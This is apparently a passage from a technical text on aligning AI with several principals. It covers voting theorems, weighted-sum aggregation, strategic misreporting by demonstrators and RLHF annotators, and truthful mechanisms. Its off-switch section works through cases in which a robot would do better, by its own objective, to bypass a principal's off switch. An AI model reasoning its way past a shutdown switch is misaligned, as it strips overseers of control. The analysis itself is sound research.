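| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules that count every voter equally pick three different winners here. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In direct majority contests, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and B wins.

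### What Arrow's theorem assumes

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can remove this difficulty entirely. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and it shows that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is complete and has no cycles.
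- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: no one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting meets every condition except ordering, and the Borda count every condition except independence.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the sum or maximin because it assumes that individual rankings are the only input, while both rules also compare welfare between people. With these comparisons, the independence condition lets the group's ranking of two batches depend on how much each person gets from those two batches, not just on which one each person prefers. Tripling one person's reward can therefore change the sum's choice even when nobody's ranking has changed.

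The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when each person has a numerical scale, if nobody can compare one person's scale with another's. A robot that learns every θ perfectly from behaviour still can't make that comparison. The sum of rewards meets all five conditions once units can be meaningfully compared between people, and maximin meets them once levels can be.

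### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

If the robot can compare rewards between people, it still has to choose a formula. John Harsanyi, another economist, argued that only a weighted sum will do. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the theorem for artificial agents. It concerns lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has these premises:

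1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They are complete and transitive, they vary continuously with the probabilities, and they satisfy independence: if someone prefers p to q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't reverse the preference. Such a person maximises the expected value of some utility function Vᵢ.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so they too have a utility function, V.
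3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well (Pareto indifference).
4. Everyone uses the same probabilities. This premise often goes unstated.

It follows that, for some constant c and weights wᵢ,

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ.

The premises rule out maximin, as a coin toss between ninety staples and ninety paperclips shows. The toss gives each of the three people an expected reward of 45, the same as a guaranteed batch of 45 paperclips and 45 staples, so by premise 3 the group must be indifferent between the two. But if the robot applies maximin to outcomes and then averages, the batch scores 45 and the toss scores 18, because somebody gets only 18 whichever way the coin lands. If the robot instead applies maximin to people's expected rewards, the batch and the toss both score 45. But then ninety staples scores 18, as does ninety paperclips,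 while a toss between these two equally good outcomes scores 45, which violates independence.

Some people will see this last case as an objection to premise 2 instead. When the robot can satisfy only one of two people, a coin toss gives both a chance, and a group that cares about fairness could reasonably prefer the toss to satisfying either person for certain.

A second dispute is about what the sum in the theorem measures. The utility function Vᵢ describes how a person ranks lotteries, and it need not measure how well that person's life goes. Suppose each person's wellbeing is the logarithm of her reward. She ranks the three batches the same way by either measure, but adding up logarithms gives the same ranking as the Nash product. A robot that maximises total wellbeing therefore makes the even split, while one that maximises the sum of the Vᵢ makes staples. Sen and John Weymark argued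 on such grounds that Harsanyi had not derived utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing. A defender can answer that the risks people will run for something are the best evidence of how much good it does them, but the theorem does not establish this premise about wellbeing.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Tripling someone's utility function and dividing her weight by three leaves the group's preferences unchanged, so the theorem cannot show that people count equally. With only the premises above, a weight can be negative. Pitis accepts this so that a group can override a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. A stronger Pareto condition makes every weight positive, but it doesn't make them equal. A designer who accepts all the premises therefore knows the form of the objective but still has to decide how much each person counts.

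### Principals who predict different things

The fourth premise fails when principals disagree about facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out what a machine should do for two such people. He requires only that its policy be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both people when each judges by their own beliefs. Every such policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights w₁ and w₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the people's utility functions and E₁ and E₂ are expectations under their respective beliefs.

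Critch turns this into a problem with a single planner. Imagine that a hidden coin, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, decides both whose beliefs describe the world and whose utility the machine should maximise. The expected utility of a policy in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above. An ideal planner would update its belief about the coin as evidence came in, so each observation multiplies a person's weight by the probability that this person had given it. After observations o, the machine therefore chooses the action that maximises

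w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

If both people hold the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects a utility of 27. A robot that gives their utilities fixed, equal weights splits the cake, and each expects 20. Critch proves that with any fixed weights, at least one of them expects less than 27.

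The effect on an office robot would be quick. With two principals, θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8, and equal weights, the even split scores 50 and either extreme batch scores 45. After one observation that the first person thought nine times as likely as the second did, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and ninety staples score 66.6. After three such observations, the second person's weight is 1/730. The weights concentrate on one person much as a belief about a single person's θ would concentrate on one value, although both people are still present and their preferences haven't changed.

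It is doubtful that a robot should behave this way, because the benefit depends on beliefs that cannot both be right. The Encyclopedia's article describes two men who each prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and it treats their agreement as weak evidence that the duel is a good idea. The cake policy has the same defect, since for any single probability of seeing red, its expected utilities total 30, compared with 40 for splitting the cake. Pitis makes a related criticism of later work by Desai, Critch and Russell. The criticism is that if the machine has better information than its principals, a policy built on their beliefs is worse for them than one built on the machine's own, so designers should first try to reconcile the differing probabilities.

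The result is more convincing as an account of what two people would agree to before they know who is right. Even then, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that the agreement amounts to a bet and lasts only if the loser upholds it afterwards. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement. Critch acknowledges that a machine can satisfy it while ignoring one principal altogether, and that a real agreement must give each side at least what it could get without the other. His theorem also assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks Bob has seen something she has not, she has reason to change her mind instead of betting.

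### Principals who discount the future differently

People also differ in patience, and a fixed weighted sum handles this badly even when they agree on every fact. Pitis illustrates the problem with one person's competing desires to work and to play, but his numbers fit two principals equally well. Suppose the robot makes either paperclips or staples each day. The first person gets 0.5 from each day of paperclips and has a discount factor of 0.5, so a day's delay halves the value. The second gets 0.3 from each day of staples and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two people's discounted totals gives:

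| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Paperclips every day | 1.00 |
| Staples every day | 3.00 |
| One day of paperclips, then staples | 3.20 |
| Two days of paperclips, then staples | 3.18 |

The robot makes paperclips today and plans to switch to staples tomorrow. But the same table applies the next day, so it makes paperclips again and puts off the switch another day. It ends up making paperclips every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

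Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He adds dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's premises, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices must match tomorrow's preferences. He also requires the method to work for any combination of individual preferences and to give each person some influence. No group preference can meet all these conditions if rewards are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. In the proof, Pitis considers two policies between which the first person is indifferent and the second is not. Only the second person's preferences matter to that comparison, so the group must discount the future as the second person does. By the same argument with the roles reversed, it must also discount as the first does. Both can hold only if the two discount factors are equal.

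The conflict disappears if the weights depend on history. After each step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, so it needs to store only one extra number per person. In the example, the weights after one day are 0.5 and 0.9. Staples from then on are worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of paperclips followed by staples is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the robot keeps to its plan.

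This remedy gives patient people more and more control. After ten days, the first person's weight is about 0.3 per cent of the second's. The remedy also binds the robot to whatever people wanted on the first day, and Pitis doubts that later generations should have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. He suggests letting the weights drift slowly back towards their starting values. If the drift is slow enough, the robot in the example still makes paperclips once and then staples, but the method departs slightly from dynamic consistency. Imposing one discount factor on everyone would also remove the conflict, but Pitis leaves open whether any factor deserves to be imposed.

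### The case for social choice theory in alignment

Social choice theory, which includes Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems, is the study of rules for making collective decisions. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use it openly to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine the responses. They expect a deliberately chosen rule to produce fairer systems and wider acceptance than the implicit rule in pooled training. They also expect better answers on questions of fact, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

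Two main methods have been proposed for combining several people's rewards into one objective. Developers could have a jury rank several responses to each prompt, then combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, they could train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then apply a welfare function to the predicted ratings of a representative sample of the population. The second method can account for strength of preference, but only if everyone means the same thing by a rating of 7.

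The theory can also warn developers about known mistakes. Suppose 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins a vote on first choices with 48 per cent. Near-copies can cause a similar problem in reward learning, because language models produce many of them and ordinary reward learning resembles the Borda count, which is also sensitive to copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that have many others like them. It depends on a chosen measure of similarity, which the designer then has to defend.

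The survey's main reservation is that classical social choice leaves out two parts of the problem. A reward model must generalise to responses, prompts and people that were not in its data, and the trained system's behaviour ultimately matters more than the reward model's rankings. Guarantees from the theory can fail during training. If each response can be scored independently, ordinary reward learning ranks x above y whenever everyone prefers x. But a practical reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, even with a simple linear model and complete data, the best overall fit can rank y above x, because getting this unanimous comparison wrong allows a better match to others that affect the fit more. The theory can still be useful to developers, but they have to check its guarantees again after training.

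Conitzer and colleagues also question whether one system should serve everyone. Groups with different values could have different AI systems, just as people who disagree about dinner can go to different restaurants. But separate systems could divide people needlessly and conflict with one another. Some institutions also have to settle on a single system, as the US federal government would if it adopted one that affected every citizen.

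## People who have reason to misreport what they want

To apply a welfare function, a robot must learn people's rewards from what they say or do. A single principal has no reason to mislead it, because she and the robot receive the same reward. With several principals, the robot maximises a score for the group while each person cares about her own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

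Suppose the robot in the office-supplies example adds up the rewards of two invented people, Ana with θ = 0.3 and Ben with θ = 0.6.

| Batch | Ana | Ben | Total | Total if Ana claims 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 90) | 63 | 36 | 99 | 108 |
| (50, 50) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| (90, 0) | 27 | 54 | 81 | 72 |

If both are honest, the robot makes the even split. If Ana instead claims that her θ is 0.2, it makes ninety staples, so she gains 13 and Ben loses 14. Any claim below about 0.289 has the same effect. If Ana is honest and Ben claims that his θ is more than about 0.811, the robot makes ninety paperclips, so he gains 4 and she loses 23.

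Anyone with θ below 4/9 likes staples best and paperclips least, so claiming θ = 0 never serves them worse than telling the truth. For the same reason, anyone above 5/9 can safely claim θ = 1. If Ana and Ben both exaggerate in this way, their claims cancel out and the robot makes the even split. But suppose three people have θ = 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Their true total is 153 for paperclips, 150 for the split and 117 for staples. If each claims the nearer extreme, staples appear to be worth 180 and the robot makes them. The sum rule has become a majority vote, so the third person's stronger preference makes no difference. A robot that expected exaggeration could discount the claims, but it would then know only which extreme each person leans towards.

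Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) modelled this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an ICML workshop paper. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed the model in a NeurIPS workshop paper with the same main title. In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot acts for N people, each with a private reward function Rᵢ. The robot tries to maximise a welfare function W(R₁, …, R_N) without knowing the individual functions, and each person tries to maximise her own Rᵢ. Both papers concentrate on games in which people first demonstrate what they want and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards.

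### Gibbard's theorem

Ideally, people could decide how to act without guessing what others will do. Allan Gibbard called a procedure straightforward if every participant always has a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good for her as any other, whatever the others do. The sum rule is not straightforward. Someone with θ = 0.5 likes the even split best. If her only colleague claims 0, she must claim at least 8/9 to get it, but if the colleague claims 1, she must claim at most 1/9.

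The theorem in Gibbard (1978), *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, covers procedures with finitely many people, strategies and outcomes, including procedures that use chance. Fickinger and colleagues apply it by treating each possible demonstration as a strategy and each course of action by the robot as an outcome. It follows that every straightforward procedure is a random mixture of two kinds:

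- Duple procedures, which can only ever produce one of two fixed outcomes.
- Unilateral procedures, in which one person chooses from a menu of lotteries over outcomes and nobody else has any influence.

The theorem also requires each demonstration to be "versatile", meaning it is dominant for a range of reward functions, not just one.

A random mixture need not always favour the same person. In an earlier result about voting with rankings, Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that the only strategy-proof procedures that guarantee Pareto optimal outcomes are mixtures of dictatorships, which pick one person at random with fixed odds and give her what she wants.

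The theorem can fail if people's preferences are known to follow a pattern. In the paperclip example, nobody likes both extreme batches better than the split. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and with them nobody gains by misreporting under a median rule, where the robot takes the median of the claimed values of θ and makes the best batch for that value. Someone below the median cannot lower it by claiming less. For Ana and Ben, the designer could add a fixed third entry of 0.5, which keeps the median at 0.5 however far they exaggerate. But for the group with θ = 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the robot would make staples under this rule, worth 117 in total instead of 153. Fickinger and colleagues mention single-peaked preferences but don't rely on them, because reward functions for real tasks can have many peaks.

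### Computing a misleading demonstration

Fickinger, Critch and their co-authors argue that, for a common family of learning methods, working out the right lie doesn't take long enough to make a manipulable procedure safe in practice. In the method they analyse, the robot assumes that every demonstrator plans almost optimally for the same reward function, which is a weighted sum of features such as the numbers of paperclips and staples. The robot chooses the weights that make the pooled demonstrations most likely. With these weights, the expected feature values of the robot's policy equal the average feature values of the demonstrations.

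A dishonest demonstrator can therefore work backwards:

1. She works out φ*, the features of the behaviour she wants from the robot.
2. She multiplies φ* by the number of demonstrators, N, and subtracts the features of everyone else's demonstrations. The result is the demonstration that would bring the average to φ*.
3. She finds the possible behaviour whose features are closest to that target, as measured by squared distance.

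If she wants an even mix and her only colleague has made two paperclips, her target is 2 × (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 2), so she makes two staples. In larger problems, the third step is to choose how often to take each action in each state at each time. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The ICML paper tests a version of this in a simulated grid with three features. The demonstrator valued the first two at 0.9 and 1. She did best with her honest route when the other person valued only the first feature, but when the other person valued only the third, the solver found a misleading route that served her better.

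The third step minimises a distance between features, which is only a proxy for the reward she will get from the robot, so the method may miss the best possible lie. She also has to know or guess the other demonstrations. But an imperfect lie can still do damage. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay to make racist comments, an example that Fickinger and colleagues discuss.

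### Demonstrations that are real work

Their proposed solution is to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. Someone who makes staples only to mislead the robot then has to live with those staples. Person i chooses her demonstration τᵢ to maximise

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))],

where τ₋ᵢ stands for the other people's demonstrations, g is the procedure that turns demonstrations into the robot's behaviour, and β is the weight she puts on her own work relative to the robot's. The paper calls procedures of this kind "collegial".

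The paper states that if rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, every procedure is straightforward once β exceeds M. When the demonstration and the robot's behaviour each consist of one action, a person who chooses anything short of her best action loses at least β, and the robot can give her at most M. But M is the limit for a single step, and over T steps the robot's behaviour could be worth up to TM, so this reasoning would require β > TM. Also, someone with two equally good best actions can still choose between them strategically without losing anything. For rewards that are not whole numbers, the paper's condition is β > M/δ, where δ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one.

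A smaller β can still help. The paper considers a plurality vote among three people over three options, with ties broken at random. Each person's rewards for the options add up to 1. Lying helps a voter only if the other two vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes that option win. She gains by lying if her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true of one third of all possible reward functions.

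With β = 1, voting for an option means carrying it out, so by lying she also loses the difference in reward between her first and second choices. Someone with rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain about 0.07 from the robot by lying but lose 0.1 on her own work, so she votes honestly. The share of people who would gain by lying falls to 1/9. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3(1 + 2β)) for any β, which never reaches zero because some people barely prefer their first choice to their second.

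The robot may also learn too little from honest demonstrations. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot let people act in turn and carry out a person's choice only if she has not chosen it before. Someone who prefers rewards sooner then chooses her options in order from best to worst. The robot gives an option 1/t points when it is someone's t-th choice, and picks options with probability proportional to their points, except that it occasionally picks at random regardless of points. With m options, the procedure's distortion grows no faster than √(m log m).

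### When the robot does most of the work

In the paperclip game, a person makes two items and the robot then makes 90 or 100. Suppose two people demonstrate, and the robot assumes that each makes what she would make if it weren't there. It then estimates θ as 1/4 for someone who makes two staples and 3/4 for someone who makes two paperclips. One person, with θ = 0.2, makes two staples. If the other, with θ = 0.48, honestly makes two staples as well, the robot makes 90 staples, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes two paperclips instead, the robot makes 50 of each item, which are worth 50 to her. By misreporting, she loses 0.08 on the items she makes herself and gains 3.2 on the robot's, while her colleague loses 22 on the robot's.

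The β needed to keep her honest depends on how close she is to indifference:

| Her θ | Gain from the robot | Cost on her own work | Honest if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 0.48 | 3.2 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.49 | 4.1 | 0.04 | 102.5 |

If β is the number of times she repeats her demonstration, a β of 40 means she makes eighty items herself, almost as many as the robot. In the NeurIPS paper's grid simulation, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100.

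The ICML paper suggests lengthening the demonstration phase. For a plurality rule followed by a single action from the robot, this guarantees honesty if each person demonstrates more than 2C/ε times, where C is a cap on rewards and ε is the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best rewards. If C is 1 and ε is 0.01, each person must give more than 200 demonstrations for one action by the robot. The solution therefore works best where the robot adds little to what people do themselves, though people usually want it to add a lot. Consequences outside the demonstrations could also deter misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where abuse has consequences, but they did not test this.

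### Strategic feedback in 2025 and 2026

Annotators who train language models can be similarly tempted to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats them as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined. Pooled reward learning can behave like a Borda count, which a few people can manipulate. In the earlier example with 23 voters, option C beat B by 25 points to 24. If two of the nine voters who rank the options B, C, A instead report B, A, C, C drops to 23 points and their favourite, B, wins with 24.

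Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one annotator who lies strategically can reduce the average utility from an existing method almost to zero, even when nearly the maximum was achievable. In their example, she overstates her preference about a feature that affects nobody's utility.

Under a strategyproof method, honesty is always a dominant strategy. However, the paper proves that with k annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the learning problem into a vote, where the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships and rules with two possible outcomes. Both kinds of rule can give low average utility, because a dictator may want what everyone else dislikes and the two possible outcomes may both be nearly worthless.

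The paper's own method leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It estimates each annotator's reward weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, an annotator can gain at most roughly κ√(d/n) by lying, where κ depends on how well her comparisons cover the possible policies. If everyone is honest, the loss in average utility is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with the second term also multiplied by a similar measure of coverage.

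These guarantees assume that a policy can set each feature independently. The office robot doesn't meet this assumption, since it cannot make both ninety paperclips and ninety staples. The bound on the loss also assumes that the median approaches the average as the group grows. In the earlier group of ten, the median θ is 0.55 and the average is 0.33, and adding more people in the same proportions would not close this gap.

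Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead let people vote separately on every question the system will face, choosing between two responses each time. They prove that this is strategyproof if each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and if an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely. Letting one randomly drawn person decide is a special case, and a single trained model can at least approximately reproduce the average effects of doing so.

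This result partly defends ordinary RLHF. Suppose annotators make no errors and the system later faces the same mix of questions as in training. A model trained on their pooled comparisons then chooses its answers at random, with probabilities that give everyone the same average utility as following a randomly drawn annotator. Nobody gains by lying under these conditions. The result does not cover a system that always gives the top-scoring answer, so the Borda example is still a problem for such a system.

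Random dictatorship ignores how much people care. Choosing between paperclips and staples for the group of ten, it picks paperclips six times out of ten, so the average reward is 41.9 instead of 60.3. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case. They found only limited losses on data about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, because the data lacked the extreme conflicts behind the worst case. These results measure how much reward random dictatorship loses, and they cannot show how often people would lie under another procedure.

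**Payments.** Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from economics, each person pays the amount by which her participation reduces the others' total reward. Without Ana, the robot would make paperclips, worth 54 to Ben. If she is honest, he gets 50, so she pays 4 and keeps 46. If she claims 0.2, he gets 36, so she pays 18 and keeps 45. Honesty is a dominant strategy provided that money is worth the same amount of reward to everyone. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies how to use VCG to allocate resources when people compare options instead of reporting exact costs. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

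Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study a platform whose workers report on matters such as whether a road is congested. The platform later checks their answers against road sensors and gives more weight to accurate workers. The paper proves that workers report truthfully under this scheme and that the platform's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But the scheme only works when there is a fact to check, and no sensor can establish whether Ana values staples as much as she claims.

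### When one person holds the off switch

Even honest people can create a problem for the robot if only one of them controls the off switch. Neither of the 2020 papers on multi-principal games includes a switch, but the same numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose Ana holds the switch and the robot proposes to replace the even split with ninety staples. She gains 13, so she permits the change, although Ben loses 14 and the total falls by 1. The one-person argument for deferring no longer holds, because Ana uses the switch to protect her own reward, not the total that the robot maximises.

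Let u_A and u_B be the changes in Ana's and Ben's rewards. If the robot waits for Ana's decision, its expected gain is

Pr(u_A ≥ 0) × E[u_A + u_B | u_A ≥ 0].

Waiting for Ana's decision is at least as good as refraining only if the changes she allows benefit the group on average, and at least as good as acting at once only if the changes she blocks would not. A single principal always meets both conditions, but Ana may meet neither. If the robot instead proposes to replace ninety staples with the even split, the total would rise by 1 but Ana would lose 13, so she presses the switch. A robot that knows both values of θ would then do better, by its own objective, to bypass the switch.

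When the robot is uncertain, deferring to Ana can still be worthwhile. Suppose it proposes to replace the split with ninety staples for n people, whose values of θ are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ana permits the change when her θ is below 4/9. This gives her an expected gain of 80/9, as in the one-person game. But her decision carries no information about the others, who each lose 5 on average when she permits the change, an expected loss of 20/9. The group's expected gain is therefore

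(80 − 20(n − 1))/9.

This is positive for up to four people, zero for five and negative for larger groups. Correlation between people's preferences also matters. With two people, if Ben's θ is always one minus Ana's, the change always lowers the total by 10, so waiting for Ana's decision loses about 4.4 on average.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that deferring can also be a mistake with a single, perfectly rational human if the human cannot see everything the robot sees. But Ana already knows what the change is worth to her, so giving her more information would not solve the problem here.

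The designer could give everyone a switch. Any action that goes ahead would then leave no one worse off, so waiting would never be worse than refraining. For two people with independent θs, the expected gain is about 7.9, compared with 6.7 if only Ana has a switch and 10.5 if the robot could learn both values. But one person who would lose 1 could block a change worth 60 to another, and a robot confident of those numbers would again have reason to bypass the switches.

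A majority vote on each proposal would avoid giving everyone a veto. With only two possible outcomes, permit or block, nobody gains by voting dishonestly. But a majority with a weak preference could override a minority with a strong one, as in the group of ten.

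## When a person's preferences change

One person's preferences can also conflict over time, since what she wants in June may differ from what she wanted in May. A preference change is a change in how a person evaluates the same fully described outcome. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that such changes can be gradual or abrupt, lasting or brief, and can come from outside forces, from within or from no specific cause. The CIRL game leaves them out because its θ never changes.

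### Four things that resemble it

Suppose a person who has always asked the office robot for paperclips now asks for staples. Her θ may have fallen, but four other explanations are possible, and a designer can add each to the game while keeping θ fixed.

| Why she asks for staples | What the designer adds |
|---|---|
| She made a mistake | Randomness in how she chooses |
| She learned that the paperclips rust | Rust in the state, and her belief about it |
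| The annual audit has begun, and audits need staples | The audit in the state |
| She tried staples and found that she likes them | Her current estimate of θ |
| She values the same batch differently | A θ that changes over time |

The audit is the easiest to handle because the reward already depends on the state. The rust is harder because both players in a standard CIRL game see the whole state. If she can learn a new fact, some of the state was hidden from her, so the robot has to track what she believes as well as what she wants.

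A designer could remove the last row by adding the date to the state. Someone who likes paperclips in May and staples in June then has a single reward function that depends on the month. This is harmless for predicting her choices, but it also assumes that each batch should be scored by her tastes on the day it arrives. She may not agree with that in May, when she places the order.

In the fourth row, θ is fixed but the person doesn't know it yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this case as a repeated choice among several options. In each round she asks for one, the robot picks that option or another, and she sees how good the robot's pick was. The robot sees only her requests. Its best policy solves a POMDP whose hidden state is θ and what she has learned so far, so standard planning methods still apply.

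A robot can harm a person if it mistakes her learning for random error. Suppose her first staples jam and she asks for paperclips from then on. If the robot assumes that she already knows her tastes and gives her what she requests most often, neither of them will try staples again. The paper proves that such a pair can settle permanently on the worse option. In its simulations, with four options and 50 rounds, a robot that made this mistake left four of five kinds of learner worse off than they would have been without help. A robot with the right model of the learner helped all but one kind, which already chose almost perfectly on its own. In one version, the robot learned to try the options for the learner first, then watch what the learner asked for, and only then act on those requests. All the learners were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how real people learn what they like.

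### Reversals in a study of kidney allocation

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 comparisons, each between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependants, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

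Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order each time. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, each patient had two features in their favour and the remaining four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

Participants gave an answer other than their usual one about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so least often when seven features favoured the same option. Participants who considered more features did this more often, as did those who took longer to answer.

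Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then divided participants at the median on how consistently each person answered the repeated questions and on how well that person's models agreed from one session to the next. By this split, 147 people were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both.

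A neural network trained on some of one person's answers and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on average for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse as the number of comparisons since training increased. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

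The paper argues that the reversals are more than random noise because they are more common when the choice is difficult. This is doubtful, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern for someone whose preferences never change. With β = 1, she would depart from her usual answer 6 per cent of the time if the difference in utility between two patients were 2.75, and 20 per cent of the time if it were half as large. Noise would also explain much of the higher prediction error, because nobody can predict a random slip.

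The trends over time are better evidence of change because constant noise would not produce them, though fatigue could. Participants with consistent answers came to rely on fewer features in later sessions, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have been tired and saving effort, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the recorded choices are the same in both. The pairs repeated within a session could help a little. Few people change their moral outlook during one survey, so reversals within a session mostly reflect noise, and only a higher rate of reversals between sessions could indicate change. Participants also had to choose one of the two patients, so some reversals may come from pairs they could not rank.

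Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. Their participants were members of the public judging invented patients, and the study lasted days, so it provides little evidence about how doctors decide or how anyone's values develop over years.

### Keeping up with change the robot does not cause

If the robot knows how likely each change is, it can let its belief about θ spread out between observations. Suppose θ is either 0.7 or 0.3 and switches with probability 0.1 each week. A robot that learns that θ is 0.7 and then gets no further information should keep making paperclips for five weeks. By the sixth, the probability that θ is still 0.7 has dropped to 0.63 and the mean of θ to 0.55, so the robot should change to the even split.

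Usually nobody knows these probabilities. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game, which they call an online assistance game, where the human and robot don't need to know them. The two are still guaranteed about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have received. A fixed pair can respond differently to each θ, so this benchmark allows for the human's changing tastes. The human plans a good pair of policies from the θs she has seen and rarely revises the plan. The robot learns by trial and error which response to each of her actions gives the highest reward, and adjusts when she revises her plan. To do this it must see the reward after every round, which the robot in a CIRL game never does.

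Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63 per cent grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall can take 16 times as many rounds. If she and the robot agree beforehand on a code for sending it a new policy through her actions, the total grows like √T, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the average.

The 63 per cent is a worst-case figure, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee is weak for small games. If θ in the paperclip game is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best policies earn about 67.8 per round from the robot's batches, so the guarantee is about 42.8. A robot that ignores the person and always makes the even split earns 50. In a game this small, though, a designer can compute the best policies directly.

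The assumption that the sequence is settled in advance matters because the players choose their policies separately. With three possible θs and two signals, there is always some θ that the robot identifies at most half the time, however the players randomize over policies. An adversary who has watched them play can choose that θ in every round. The best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds, hence the loss of one sixth per round.

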